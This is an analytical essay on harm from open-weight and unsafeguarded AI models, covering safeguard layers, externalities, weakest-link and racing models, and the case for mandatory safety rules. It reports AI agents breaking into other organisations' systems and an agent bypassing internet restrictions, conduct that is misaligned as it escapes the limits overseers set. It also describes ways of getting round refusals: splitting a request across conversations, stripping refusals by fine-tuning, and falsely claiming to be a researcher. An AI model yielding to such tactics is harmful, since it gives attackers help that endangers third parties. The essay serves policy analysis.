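# Harm from open-weight and unsafeguarded AI models and the case for mandatory safety rules

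## Open weights, safeguards and harm to third parties

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires during training and uses to turn a prompt into an answer; a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions of them. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Both kinds are widely used. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were open-weight and Chinese-built in August 2026.

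During 2026, governments, AI companies and researchers argued over whether the law should require safety measures for open-weight and unsafeguarded models, or for powerful models of any kind. The case for mandatory rules rests mostly on harm to third parties, people who neither built the model nor chose to use it. They are harmed when someone else uses a model to write a scam, fake a nude image of a classmate or break into a company's network.

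### What a holder of the weights can do

A leading model is slow and very expensive to make, but it can be copied quickly and cheaply. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of the two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train. Its finished weights take up 60.8 gibibytes and fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

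A customer of a hosted service never receives that file, but sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. The provider can refuse the request, log it, change the model or close the account. Some providers also offer fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on examples that the customer supplies, but the altered model still runs on the provider's machines and under its rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed, arranges these forms of access on a scale from models that outsiders cannot use, through chat apps and programming interfaces, to published weights and then published weights, data and code. The main dividing line for safety is whether the file leaves the developer's servers.

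Anyone with a model's weights can run it on their own computer or a rented one, without the developer seeing the prompts. They can also fine-tune it for any purpose, merge it with another model, compress it and share the result. Much of this is useful. Bengio and colleagues mention people who adapt models to minority languages that the developer neglected, and users who keep sensitive data on their own devices. But the same access lets people train away the model's refusals, which researchers have done many times.

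A developer cannot take back weights once people have downloaded them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a listing, which deters many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy keeps it. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it. OpenAI acknowledged before publishing gpt-oss that it would have no way "to revoke access" from attackers, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open models, contains a similar admission. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could do everything a downloader can, and closed models are on average more capable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

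Companies and newspapers often call downloadable models "open source", which Hall describes as imprecise. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires more in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. A developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the result for any purpose. Most published models don't meet these requirements. Meta's Llama models, for instance, came with a restrictive licence and without their training code. The distinction matters more to researchers who want to study or rebuild a model than to the argument about harm, because a person who wants to remove a model's refusals needs only the weights.

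### The safeguards a request meets

On a hosted service a request passes several protections on its way to an answer, and further ones act afterwards. Providers differ in which of them they use. A full set, in order, looks like this:

| Safeguard | What happens | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Account check | The provider decides who may use the service, how heavily, and with which abilities switched on | Provider's servers |
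| 2. Input filter | A separate program scans the prompt and blocks it if it looks dangerous | Provider's servers |
| 3. Trained refusal | The model itself declines to help | The weights |
| 4. Output filter | A separate program scans the answer before the user sees it | Provider's servers |
| 5. Monitoring | Software or staff look for signs of misuse across a user's activity | Provider's servers |
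| 6. Ban or report | The provider closes the account and may alert the authorities | Provider's servers and staff |

Trained refusal is a built-in safeguard, and it is the only one of the six that travels with a download. Developers produce it by fine-tuning the model on demonstrations and on human ratings of its answers, and then by training it against known tricks. The other five are provider-side safeguards: they work only where a host chooses to run them. (Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did with hazardous biosecurity knowledge for gpt-oss. That protection sits in the weights too, in the form of things the model never learned.)

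The outer layers matter because refusals are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues cite an initiative that crowd-sourced over 60,000 successful attacks, each of which made a leading model break its own company's policies. Some attacks are hard for a refusal to catch even in principle. In one of their examples, a user who wants to hot-wire a car asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch and in another which wires have to touch. Either question could come from a mechanic. A provider that looks at the whole account might connect the two, but some misuse remains difficult to detect, and a strict ban policy will also shut out people doing legitimate safety research.

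A case reported in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) illustrates the last two layers. Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own hardware, there would have been no account to ban, and quite possibly nobody else would have known what they were doing.

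One reason a model may lack working safeguards is that someone has removed or weakened them, sometimes by accident. In joint guidance summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks. A firm that downloads a repackaged copy may therefore get a model with weakened refusals and see no sign of it. The companies advise checking a cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file matches the one the developer published, before relying on any test of how the model behaves.

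A model can also lack safeguards because nobody added them, which, unlike stripping them out, takes no skill. Developers often distribute open-weight models as bare files, and whoever runs one has to add the filters, usage limits and monitoring. OpenAI gives businesses that build on gpt-oss much the same warning. Many hosts will add these safeguards, and a downloaded model behind good filters may well be safer than a closed model whose provider has weak ones. Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly write that openness alone does not determine a system's risk. But once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot make every host use its safeguards, which, in the words of the guidance, "are no longer universally enforceable".

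### Costs that fall on someone else

Economists use the word externality for harm that a decision causes to people who had no part in making it. A household that burns damp wood saves money on fuel, but its neighbours breathe the smoke. When choosing its fuel, the household considers the price and the warmth but not the harm to its neighbours.

In the AI equivalent, a small company might host a downloaded image model without an output filter to save a little money on computing power. One of its users then makes a fake nude picture of a colleague. The company and the user both benefit, while the harm falls on the colleague, who has no contract with either of them.

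Developers with a reputation to protect bear part of such costs through lawsuits, bad press and lost customers. Bengio and colleagues count these pressures among the reasons that leading firms deploy their models safely. They still judge that developers "only internalise some" of the potential cost of the risks, meaning that developers bear only part of it themselves and so take only that part into account. The pressures are also weaker for people further removed from the original developer. An anonymous person who removes a model's safeguards at home has no reputation at stake and may never face a court.

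The benefits of open-weight models also reach third parties. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a critic of unrestricted release, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. A developer who gives a model away receives only part of the benefit if it is harmless and bears only part of the harm if it is dangerous. The developer's own gains and losses are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular release was a mistake, though the existence of an externality does not settle the question either.

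### The argument in four steps

The case for mandatory safety rules runs like this:

1. The least careful developers, hosts and users set the level of risk, because a person who wants to do harm will look for the weakest safeguards on offer.
2. The harm falls largely on others, so the careless have too little reason to take more care.
3. Open weights widen the group whose care matters, from a handful of companies to everyone who holds a copy.
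4. Voluntary care is therefore not enough, and some rules have to bind everybody.

Any of the four could be false while the others hold, and the sections below test them in turn.

A poorly guarded model adds danger only if it is capable enough to help attackers, so the claim that the least careful actors set the risk can apply only to capable models. The claim also depends on how many people would have to make mistakes for an attack to succeed. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) examines how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might each contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. If an attack requires several such mistakes, one careful party may be enough to stop it, even if the others are careless. The study is a forecast, with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that could prove wrong.

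The claim about open weights draws the most vocal disagreement. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) contrasts his view with that of Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, who replies that open and closed models both have vulnerabilities and that people can fix the ones they can see. That is a fair answer for a business that wants to run a secure system, but it does not address the person who seeks out a model without safeguards and has no wish to fix it.

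Hanna Foerster, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software around a model that lets it open files, run code and act without supervision. If she is right, safety also depends on the care taken by people who build harnesses, which they can do around closed models through a programming interface. Publishing a model's weights increases the number of people whose care matters, but that group already included more than model developers.

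Companies on both sides of the dispute have a commercial interest in its outcome. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe accepts that many views about AI safety are sincere but points out that cheap open models threaten the companies that voice them. The signatories of the industry letter include firms that sell the chips and cloud capacity used to run open models. These interests do not show that either side is wrong about the risk, but they are a reason to prefer test results to assurances from anyone who sells a model or the hardware that runs it.

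The conclusion is also broader than any particular law. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei argues for both voluntary measures by companies and government actions "that bind everyone". His later statement for Anthropic narrows this to compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and rejects a ban on open weights. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger is what government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. Someone can also accept that voluntary care falls short but doubt that a given rule would reach the people who take no care. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this objection to Hall, saying that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. Amodei concedes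 a version of this point, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective and that the Chinese government would have to take part.

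## When the least careful actor sets the risk

The case for binding rules begins with the claim that, however careful most developers, hosts and users are, the least careful determine how much danger everyone faces. Economists studied similar claims about dykes, military alliances and computer networks decades before chatbots existed, and found that they hold in some settings and fail in others.

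### Three ways for care to combine

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city's walls to illustrate three ways safety can depend on individual effort. If several builders work on a single wall, and the city is safe when the wall is strong enough overall, safety depends on their total effort, and a hard worker can make up for a lazy one. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, safety depends only on the weakest link. If the city has several walls, safety depends only on the highest one, a case economists call best shot.

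*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) writes the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the effort of person i and X is the protection the whole community gets. Under the total-effort rule, X is the sum of all the xᵢ, and under the best-shot rule, it is the largest xᵢ.

Individual efforts combine differently in different parts of AI safety. When programmers hunt for flaws in shared software, their efforts add up. If one laboratory works out how to recognise a dangerous request and publishes the method, every provider can copy it, so the best single effort matters most. With refusals, the least careful provider largely sets the risk, because a person who wants help with a crime needs only one capable model that will give it, however firmly the others refuse.

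Varian then works out how much effort people will choose when each weighs a private cost against a private benefit. The choice depends on each person's benefit-cost ratio, which is the value they place on the system working divided by what a unit of effort costs them. Under total effort, the person with the highest ratio does all the work and the others free-ride, enjoying the protection without contributing. With a weakest link, each person matches the others' effort up to the level that is worthwhile for them. Nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort, so the person with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone.

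The weakest-link rule discourages free-riding, because a person who slackens also loses protection. Varian shows that if everyone has the same costs and benefits, the best level they can reach by acting separately is also the best level for the group, however large the group is. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had participants contribute in sequence to a shared good under each of the three rules. The results matched the theory, which predicts the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

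In Varian's model, the problem arises when everyone benefits equally but some people face higher costs of effort than others. The best level of effort for the group then depends on the average cost, but the level people actually choose depends on the highest. A larger group makes this worse, because the highest cost among a hundred people picked at random will usually exceed the highest among three. Publishing a model's weights enlarges the group. Some of the newcomers will also place no value on safety, or will want the harm to happen. They will make no effort, which reduces the group's minimum effort to zero.

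Most real cases are less extreme. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studies "weaker-link" goods, for which low contributions reduce the result but don't fully determine it. This category probably better describes a model with poor refusals and middling abilities. Such a model makes some crimes easier, but an attacker with an ambitious plan would still prefer a stronger one.

### The chance of at least one disaster

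Accidents call for a different calculation, because nobody is looking for the lowest point in the wall. Suppose that each developer has some chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that these chances are independent, so that one developer's accident makes another's no more or less likely. If developer i causes a disaster with probability pᵢ, it avoids one with probability 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying those figures for all the developers gives the chance that every one of them avoids a disaster. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one:

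P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

The sign Π means "multiply these together". In an invented case, nine careful developers each run a 0.1% risk and a tenth developer runs a 5% risk.

| Case | Each of the nine | The tenth | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1% | 5% | 5.9% |
| The nine halve their risk | 0.05% | 5% | 5.4% |
| The tenth halves its risk | 0.1% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

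Improvements at nine of the companies together lower the total by less than half a percentage point, while the same proportional improvement at the tenth lowers it by about two and a half points.

The average risk still matters. The ten developers at the starting point have an average risk of 0.59%, and if each ran exactly that risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 5.7%, almost the same as with their actual risks. This is because the total is close to the sum of the individual risks when those risks are small. The tenth developer matters here because it contributes 5 of the 5.9 percentage points in that sum, so an inspector with time to visit one company should start there. But if the ten ran similar risks, no developer would stand out, and the inspector would have to visit them all.

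The calculation changes when a determined attacker tries all ten models. Let pᵢ now be the chance that model i gives the attacker the help they want. With nine models at 1% and one at 95%, the attacker succeeds 95.4% of the time. If the nine careful developers made their models perfect, the attacker would still succeed 95% of the time. This is very close to a pure weakest link, but only because the attacker is willing to try every model and the badly guarded one is capable enough to provide the help.

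### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous model can be released even when every developer is careful. Suppose ten developers have similarly capable models, all too dangerous to publish. Each developer tests its model honestly but has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes its model, which lets everyone download the weights. With fifty developers, the chance of at least one release rises to about 92%.

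The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement. Every developer in the example is right 19 times out of 20, yet the group avoids the mistake only three times out of five. The person who acts tends to be someone who has overestimated the benefits or missed a danger. The three philosophers recommend that each person give weight to the others' conclusions, even if their own assessment favours going ahead.

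Pooling judgements would help a great deal. If publication required at least two of the ten developers to judge the model safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 40% to about 9%. Giving every developer a veto, however, would block harmless models too often. If each developer had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking a harmless model dangerous, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would block it, and the public would lose something useful. The curse is therefore a reason for some shared judgement before release, but not for assuming that the answer should usually be no.

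Both calculations treat the developers' mistakes as unrelated. In practice, companies copy one another's methods and often run the same public tests, so their mistakes will tend to coincide. If the mistakes overlapped as much as possible, the chance of a disaster in the first example would fall from 5.9% to 5%, the tenth developer's own risk. The curse would shrink much more, from 40% to 5%, because ten identical judgements carry the same risk as one. Correlation therefore barely changes the risk from a careless outlier, but the size of the curse depends on how independently developers think. Correlation also means that if everyone relies on the same test and it misses a danger, no other developer will catch it.

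### How much developers differ

*Beyond the binary*, a report by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes large differences in developers' safety practices as of mid-2025. Some companies had robust safety protocols, while others had no structured framework. Mistral, a French developer, had published only a framework for moderating user prompts, without further tests of what its models could do. Meta had released its most advanced models as open weights without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, which did not commit the company to publish anything. These frameworks were voluntary, and outsiders could not verify that companies followed them.

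The report also gives an example of something like the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offered its R1 model as a free download, and the May 2025 version beat Opus 4 on combined benchmarks of general ability. CFG acknowledges that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. A model can be better at mathematics and programming and still know less about pathogens, so the comparison is weak evidence that R1 was dangerous. It more strongly supports the claim that two companies with comparable products made opposite choices, with no common standard for judging which was right.

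Those findings are more than a year old and mainly cover companies' published procedures. More recent evidence concerns the models themselves. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, sent more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 for refusing. Enter.co's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language article based on reporting by WIRED, puts the count at 81 of 134, with only two models passing completely. The testers said they were terrorists in some requests and security researchers in others. Models were almost nine times as likely to answer when the tester claimed, without proof, to be a researcher.

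The models clearly differ, but not simply by whether they are open or closed. CBS News reports similar scores for the two groups, while Enter.co reports that the large companies' closed models did better on average. The two reports would be consistent if closed models from smaller firms did worse.

The largest drop came after release. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, but a copy with its refusals stripped out scored about 3. All the stripped copies in the test failed. Meta's work on refusals gave no protection once someone used the altered copy, so in this case the weakest link was a downstream user. However, Tech Against Terrorism measured only whether a model provided what someone asked for, not whether a person could act on the answer. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and may have had little of value to provide.

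Since 81 of the 134 models failed, fixing one or two of the worst would do little to stop an attacker prepared to look for another. Tech Against Terrorism also counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. A rule would therefore have to cover nearly every model capable enough to be useful to an attacker, which is much harder than disciplining one developer.

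### Where the careful matter more

A model with poor safeguards may have few users. Suppose one provider's model refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests and receives a million of them a year, while a careless rival's model refuses none and receives 5,000. The careful provider then supplies 10,000 harmful answers a year and the rival supplies 5,000. Halving the careful provider's failure rate would prevent as many harmful answers as shutting down the rival.

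That comparison assumes that people give up after a refusal. The careful provider turned away 990,000 requests in this example, and if users took one in a hundred of those to the rival, the rival would supply 14,900 harmful answers and become the larger source. Whether the less careful provider or the busier one matters more therefore depends heavily on how many refused users look elsewhere.

There is some evidence that dangerous people use the popular products. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria, who had used major frontier systems to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve their operational security. It also reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable attack plans for US Government Accountability Office investigators in November 2026.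 People who can get what they need from a well-known service have no reason to search for an obscure one. The interviews cannot show how often the services refused, or what those users would have done if refusals had been stricter.

The more careful companies may also have the stronger models. A well-guarded model could do more damage if one attacker gets past its safeguards than a weaker model that anyone can misuse. Safety depends on both ability and safeguards, so the most worrying model is the most capable one that a malicious person can misuse. For the newest and most dangerous abilities, that may well be a closed model until an open-weight one catches up.

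Other harms are closer to the total-effort rule because they accumulate. Ten thousand scams do roughly ten times the damage of a thousand, and each provider that stops some of them reduces the total, whatever the others do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), expects even terrorists' use of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Juelich describes members of Boko Haram learning to jump trenches on motorcycles, which looks harmless by itself but makes the group more effective when combined with many other small improvements. For such harms, a careless provider causes damage in proportion to how much it is used. There may still be a good case for regulating that provider, but it has to rest on harm to third parties, because one provider's failure doesn't undo the care taken by the others.

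### A forecast of the first major attack

The weakest-link argument is most plausible for rare and very large attacks, where one success is enough. The Belfer Center pre-mortem, published on 15 October 2026, is about such attacks. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes.

Mistakes by developers, distributors and governments do not all combine in the same way. If one developer removes hazardous biology research from its training data, an attacker may find a model from another developer that left it in. Similarly, if one hosting site removes a model stripped of its safeguards, a determined person can look on the next. In both cases, one careless actor can defeat the precautions of the rest. Government preparation is closer to a separate layer of protection, because nobody can get round a hospital's emergency plan by switching to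 a different model. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, makes a related point in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), where he describes the government's task as making catastrophes less frequent and also "more endurable" when they happen.

The study's nine predictions concern the first major attack. Casper said in the interview that an attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors took these figures from the definitions of critical incidents and risks in certain AI laws. Casper expects the attack to come from either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

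Casper's reasoning is close to Varian's. He thinks a closed-model developer that combines refusals, filters and user monitoring can make consistent misuse very difficult, though not impossible. These safeguards are expensive. He estimates that state-of-the-art refusal training, in which the developer uses automated attacks to find weaknesses and trains the model against them, takes more than a million GPU hours. A company that gains little from safety or struggles to pay for it will do less. Developers of open-weight models have fewer reliable tools to begin with.

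Casper also says that open models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, and infers that an open-weight model might match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Even if he is right, an attacker would still have to choose the model, use it successfully and cause damage above the threshold.

The prediction about the source tests the weakest-link claim, since a major attack through a well-guarded closed model would count against it. But the prediction may be too easy to satisfy. Open-weight models and poorly guarded closed ones make up a large share of all models, and Tech Against Terrorism's results suggest that few models, open-weight or closed, have safeguards without gaps. "Poorly" is also open to interpretation. After an attack through a closed model, investigators would probably find some fault in its safeguards, which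 would let anyone claim that the forecast had come true. Reputation is not a reliable measure of safeguards, because the companies with a reputation for care had security failures during 2026. For a fair test, someone independent would need to rate the closed models' safeguards before the attack.

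## Why competition can leave safety underfunded

A firm that counts only its own costs and savings can underspend on safety, even if it is competent and means no harm. In a hypothetical example, misuse of a model would cause $1 billion of harm, and a new filter would lower the chance of that by one percentage point. The filter is then worth $10 million to society as a whole. If the firm would bear only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, the filter is worth $2 million to the firm. It will pay $1 million for the filter but not $6 million, although society would gain at either price.

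Competition makes the underfunding of safety worse. If adding a safety filter delays a launch by a month, the firm loses a month's sales, many of them to a rival. The firm counts all of those lost sales as a cost of safety, but for society most of the loss cancels out because the rival gains the sales.

### A race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

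A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases. It rises with μ, because ability then does more to decide the race and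 lowering safety improves a team's chance of winning by less.

If all the teams know each other's ability and the strongest leads the next by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That is worth the added risk only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity between the teams, so the leader chooses Δ/e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If the top two teams are almost equal in ability, the leader takes almost no precautions.

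The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to a race with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

*Chance of disaster*

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own ability, because the weaker teams cut the most corners and are less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. The race is usually safer when each team knows only its own ability, but when μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer if everyone knows everyone's ability.

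The finding about information complicates the case for making companies publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities, because rivals can use those results to see who is ahead. But the finding concerns knowledge of ability, so it is not a reason to avoid publishing safety methods.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the race has one finish line and one winner, safety work always slows a team down, and there are no customers, regulators or bystanders. Teams still cut safety, even though a disaster would wipe out everything the winner hoped to gain. Racing can therefore cause underspending on safety even if no third parties are harmed. Harm to third parties would widen the gap between what teams do and what society would want.

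### When a rule helps and when it only slows progress

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which firms earn money over many rounds. A safe firm pays an extra cost each round. An unsafe firm avoids that cost and moves v times as fast, but it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings. It also loses its income for any round in which it is caught. Some firms are always safe, some never are, and some start safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round. Firms tend to adopt the strategies of competitors that are doing better.

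In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two safe firms share the prize. Two unsafe firms reach it v times as fast but lose it with probability p, so on average they do worse than two safe firms when p is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe firm racing a safe one doesn't have to share the prize, so unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation when p is below 1 − 1/(3v), even when both firms would do better by being safe.

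With two firms and a 50% speed advantage, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, firms tend toward unsafe conduct that leaves them all worse off, and a rule helps. Above 78%, firms are already careful because of the danger to themselves, so a rule changes little. Below 33%, a rule only slows progress that would have been beneficial on average. With five firms, the upper threshold rises to 94% because a larger group is more likely to include a firm that neglects safety and wins.

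In a long race, the speed advantage hardly matters, and the result depends mainly on how often unsafe conduct is discovered. Firms may even be too cautious for their own good, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging some risk-taking in those cases.

"Worse off" and "for their own good" refer only to the racers. Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the racers' average payoff, and even when they let a disaster spread, it reaches only other racers. This is a serious omission for an argument about third parties. If outsiders lost as much as the firm from each setback, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to 17%, and if they lost ten times as much, it would fall to 3%. The upper threshold would not move, because firms ignore outsiders' losses when deciding whom to copy. Counting harm to third parties therefore greatly narrows the range in which a rule only slows firms down.

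Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, add private regulators to the race between AI companies. A government licenses the regulators, sets their targets and requires every AI company to hire one. A regulator can either pay for good staff and tools or do almost nothing. Bounties for each unsafe firm caught work badly because firms behave while a capable regulator is watching. The regulator then catches nobody, earns no bounties and stops investing, and the firms return to cutting corners. Paying every regulator and taking the money back from those that miss unsafe conduct works better, but the government must then be able to find that conduct itself.

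Bova and colleagues find that, even with no harm to outsiders, this system raises welfare between the two thresholds and lowers it slightly elsewhere. When they add an externality worth 20% of the benefit of having the new AI as soon as possible, firms behave as before, but the system improves welfare in a wider range of cases and overregulation matters less. They use 20% as an example of a large externality and do not calculate the minimum at which the system becomes worthwhile, so smaller externalities might also be enough.

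The case for regulation can depend on whether harm to outsiders is counted. For language models that spread misinformation, Bova and colleagues suppose a risk of around 50% and a fourfold speed advantage. The lower threshold is then 75%, above the supposed risk, so regulation would mostly hold firms back. If outsiders lost as much as the firms did, the threshold would fall to 37.5%, and regulation would be justified.

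The scheme also assumes that the government can make every company hire a regulator and that regulators do not collude with their clients. Voluntary agreements between companies might reduce the scheme's cost, but Bova and colleagues note that these agreements do not account for externalities.

### What experts expect

These calculations show how competition could weaken safety, but not how much damage it is likely to do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the likely damage. Between September and November 2025, they ran three rounds of a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks that they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophe,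 meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparably serious, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if firms and governments carried on as before, and a 7% chance with practical, cost-effective precautions. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14–17%, without new precautions, for competition and governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that don't keep pace with AI. The experts held developers and governments mainly responsible for dealing with most of the risks. Saeri and colleagues worry that both could weaken together, because competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and tempts them to lobby for weaker rules.

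These percentages are expert opinions, and they probably lean pessimistic. Many participants volunteered, they rated risks in their own fields, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Each expert also had to imagine what "practical" precautions would involve. The percentages can't meaningfully be added together because the risks overlap. For example, a race could lead to a careless release and then a cyberattack.

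The experts disagreed. One thought a little coordination could make the race less intense, since no developer wants to cause AI's equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident that turned many Americans against nuclear power. Another expected firms to release models they privately knew were likely to do great harm, as car and chemical companies had done with their products.

### What companies did in 2026

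Anthropic's change to its safety policy in February 2026 fits the race models closely. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, the company had pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public information, the leader's safety also depends on the size of its lead.

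Six months later, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

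These decisions count against any claim that competing firms never give up speed for safety. The August pauses are fairly weak evidence, because they were short and came after the companies' own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. By then, much of the damage from further trouble would have fallen on the companies themselves. The two rivals also slowed at about the same time, so neither fell as far behind as it would have by slowing alone. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, since OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own tests. But that decision followed a summer of bad publicity, and it does not show what OpenAI would have done without public scrutiny.

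### Reputation, customers and staff

Firms have reasons to be careful even without a law. Large customers want reliable products, and a company that can prove its models are safe may win business from one that can't. Bova and colleagues suggest that some companies might even pay more for a respected inspector. They also point out that many advocates of AI safety work inside AI companies, where they can argue for precautions or quit. In the filter example, such pressures might raise the firm's share of the harm from a fifth to a half. The firm would then pay up to $5 million for the filter, which is still less than the $10 million it is worth to everyone combined.

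Customers also care most about harm to themselves. A bank will drop a supplier whose model leaks its records, but it has less reason to drop one whose model helped someone defraud strangers. Reputation therefore protects customers better than it protects third parties, unless the harm becomes public and people can trace it to the company, as happened in the 2026 incidents.

### Publishers of free weights

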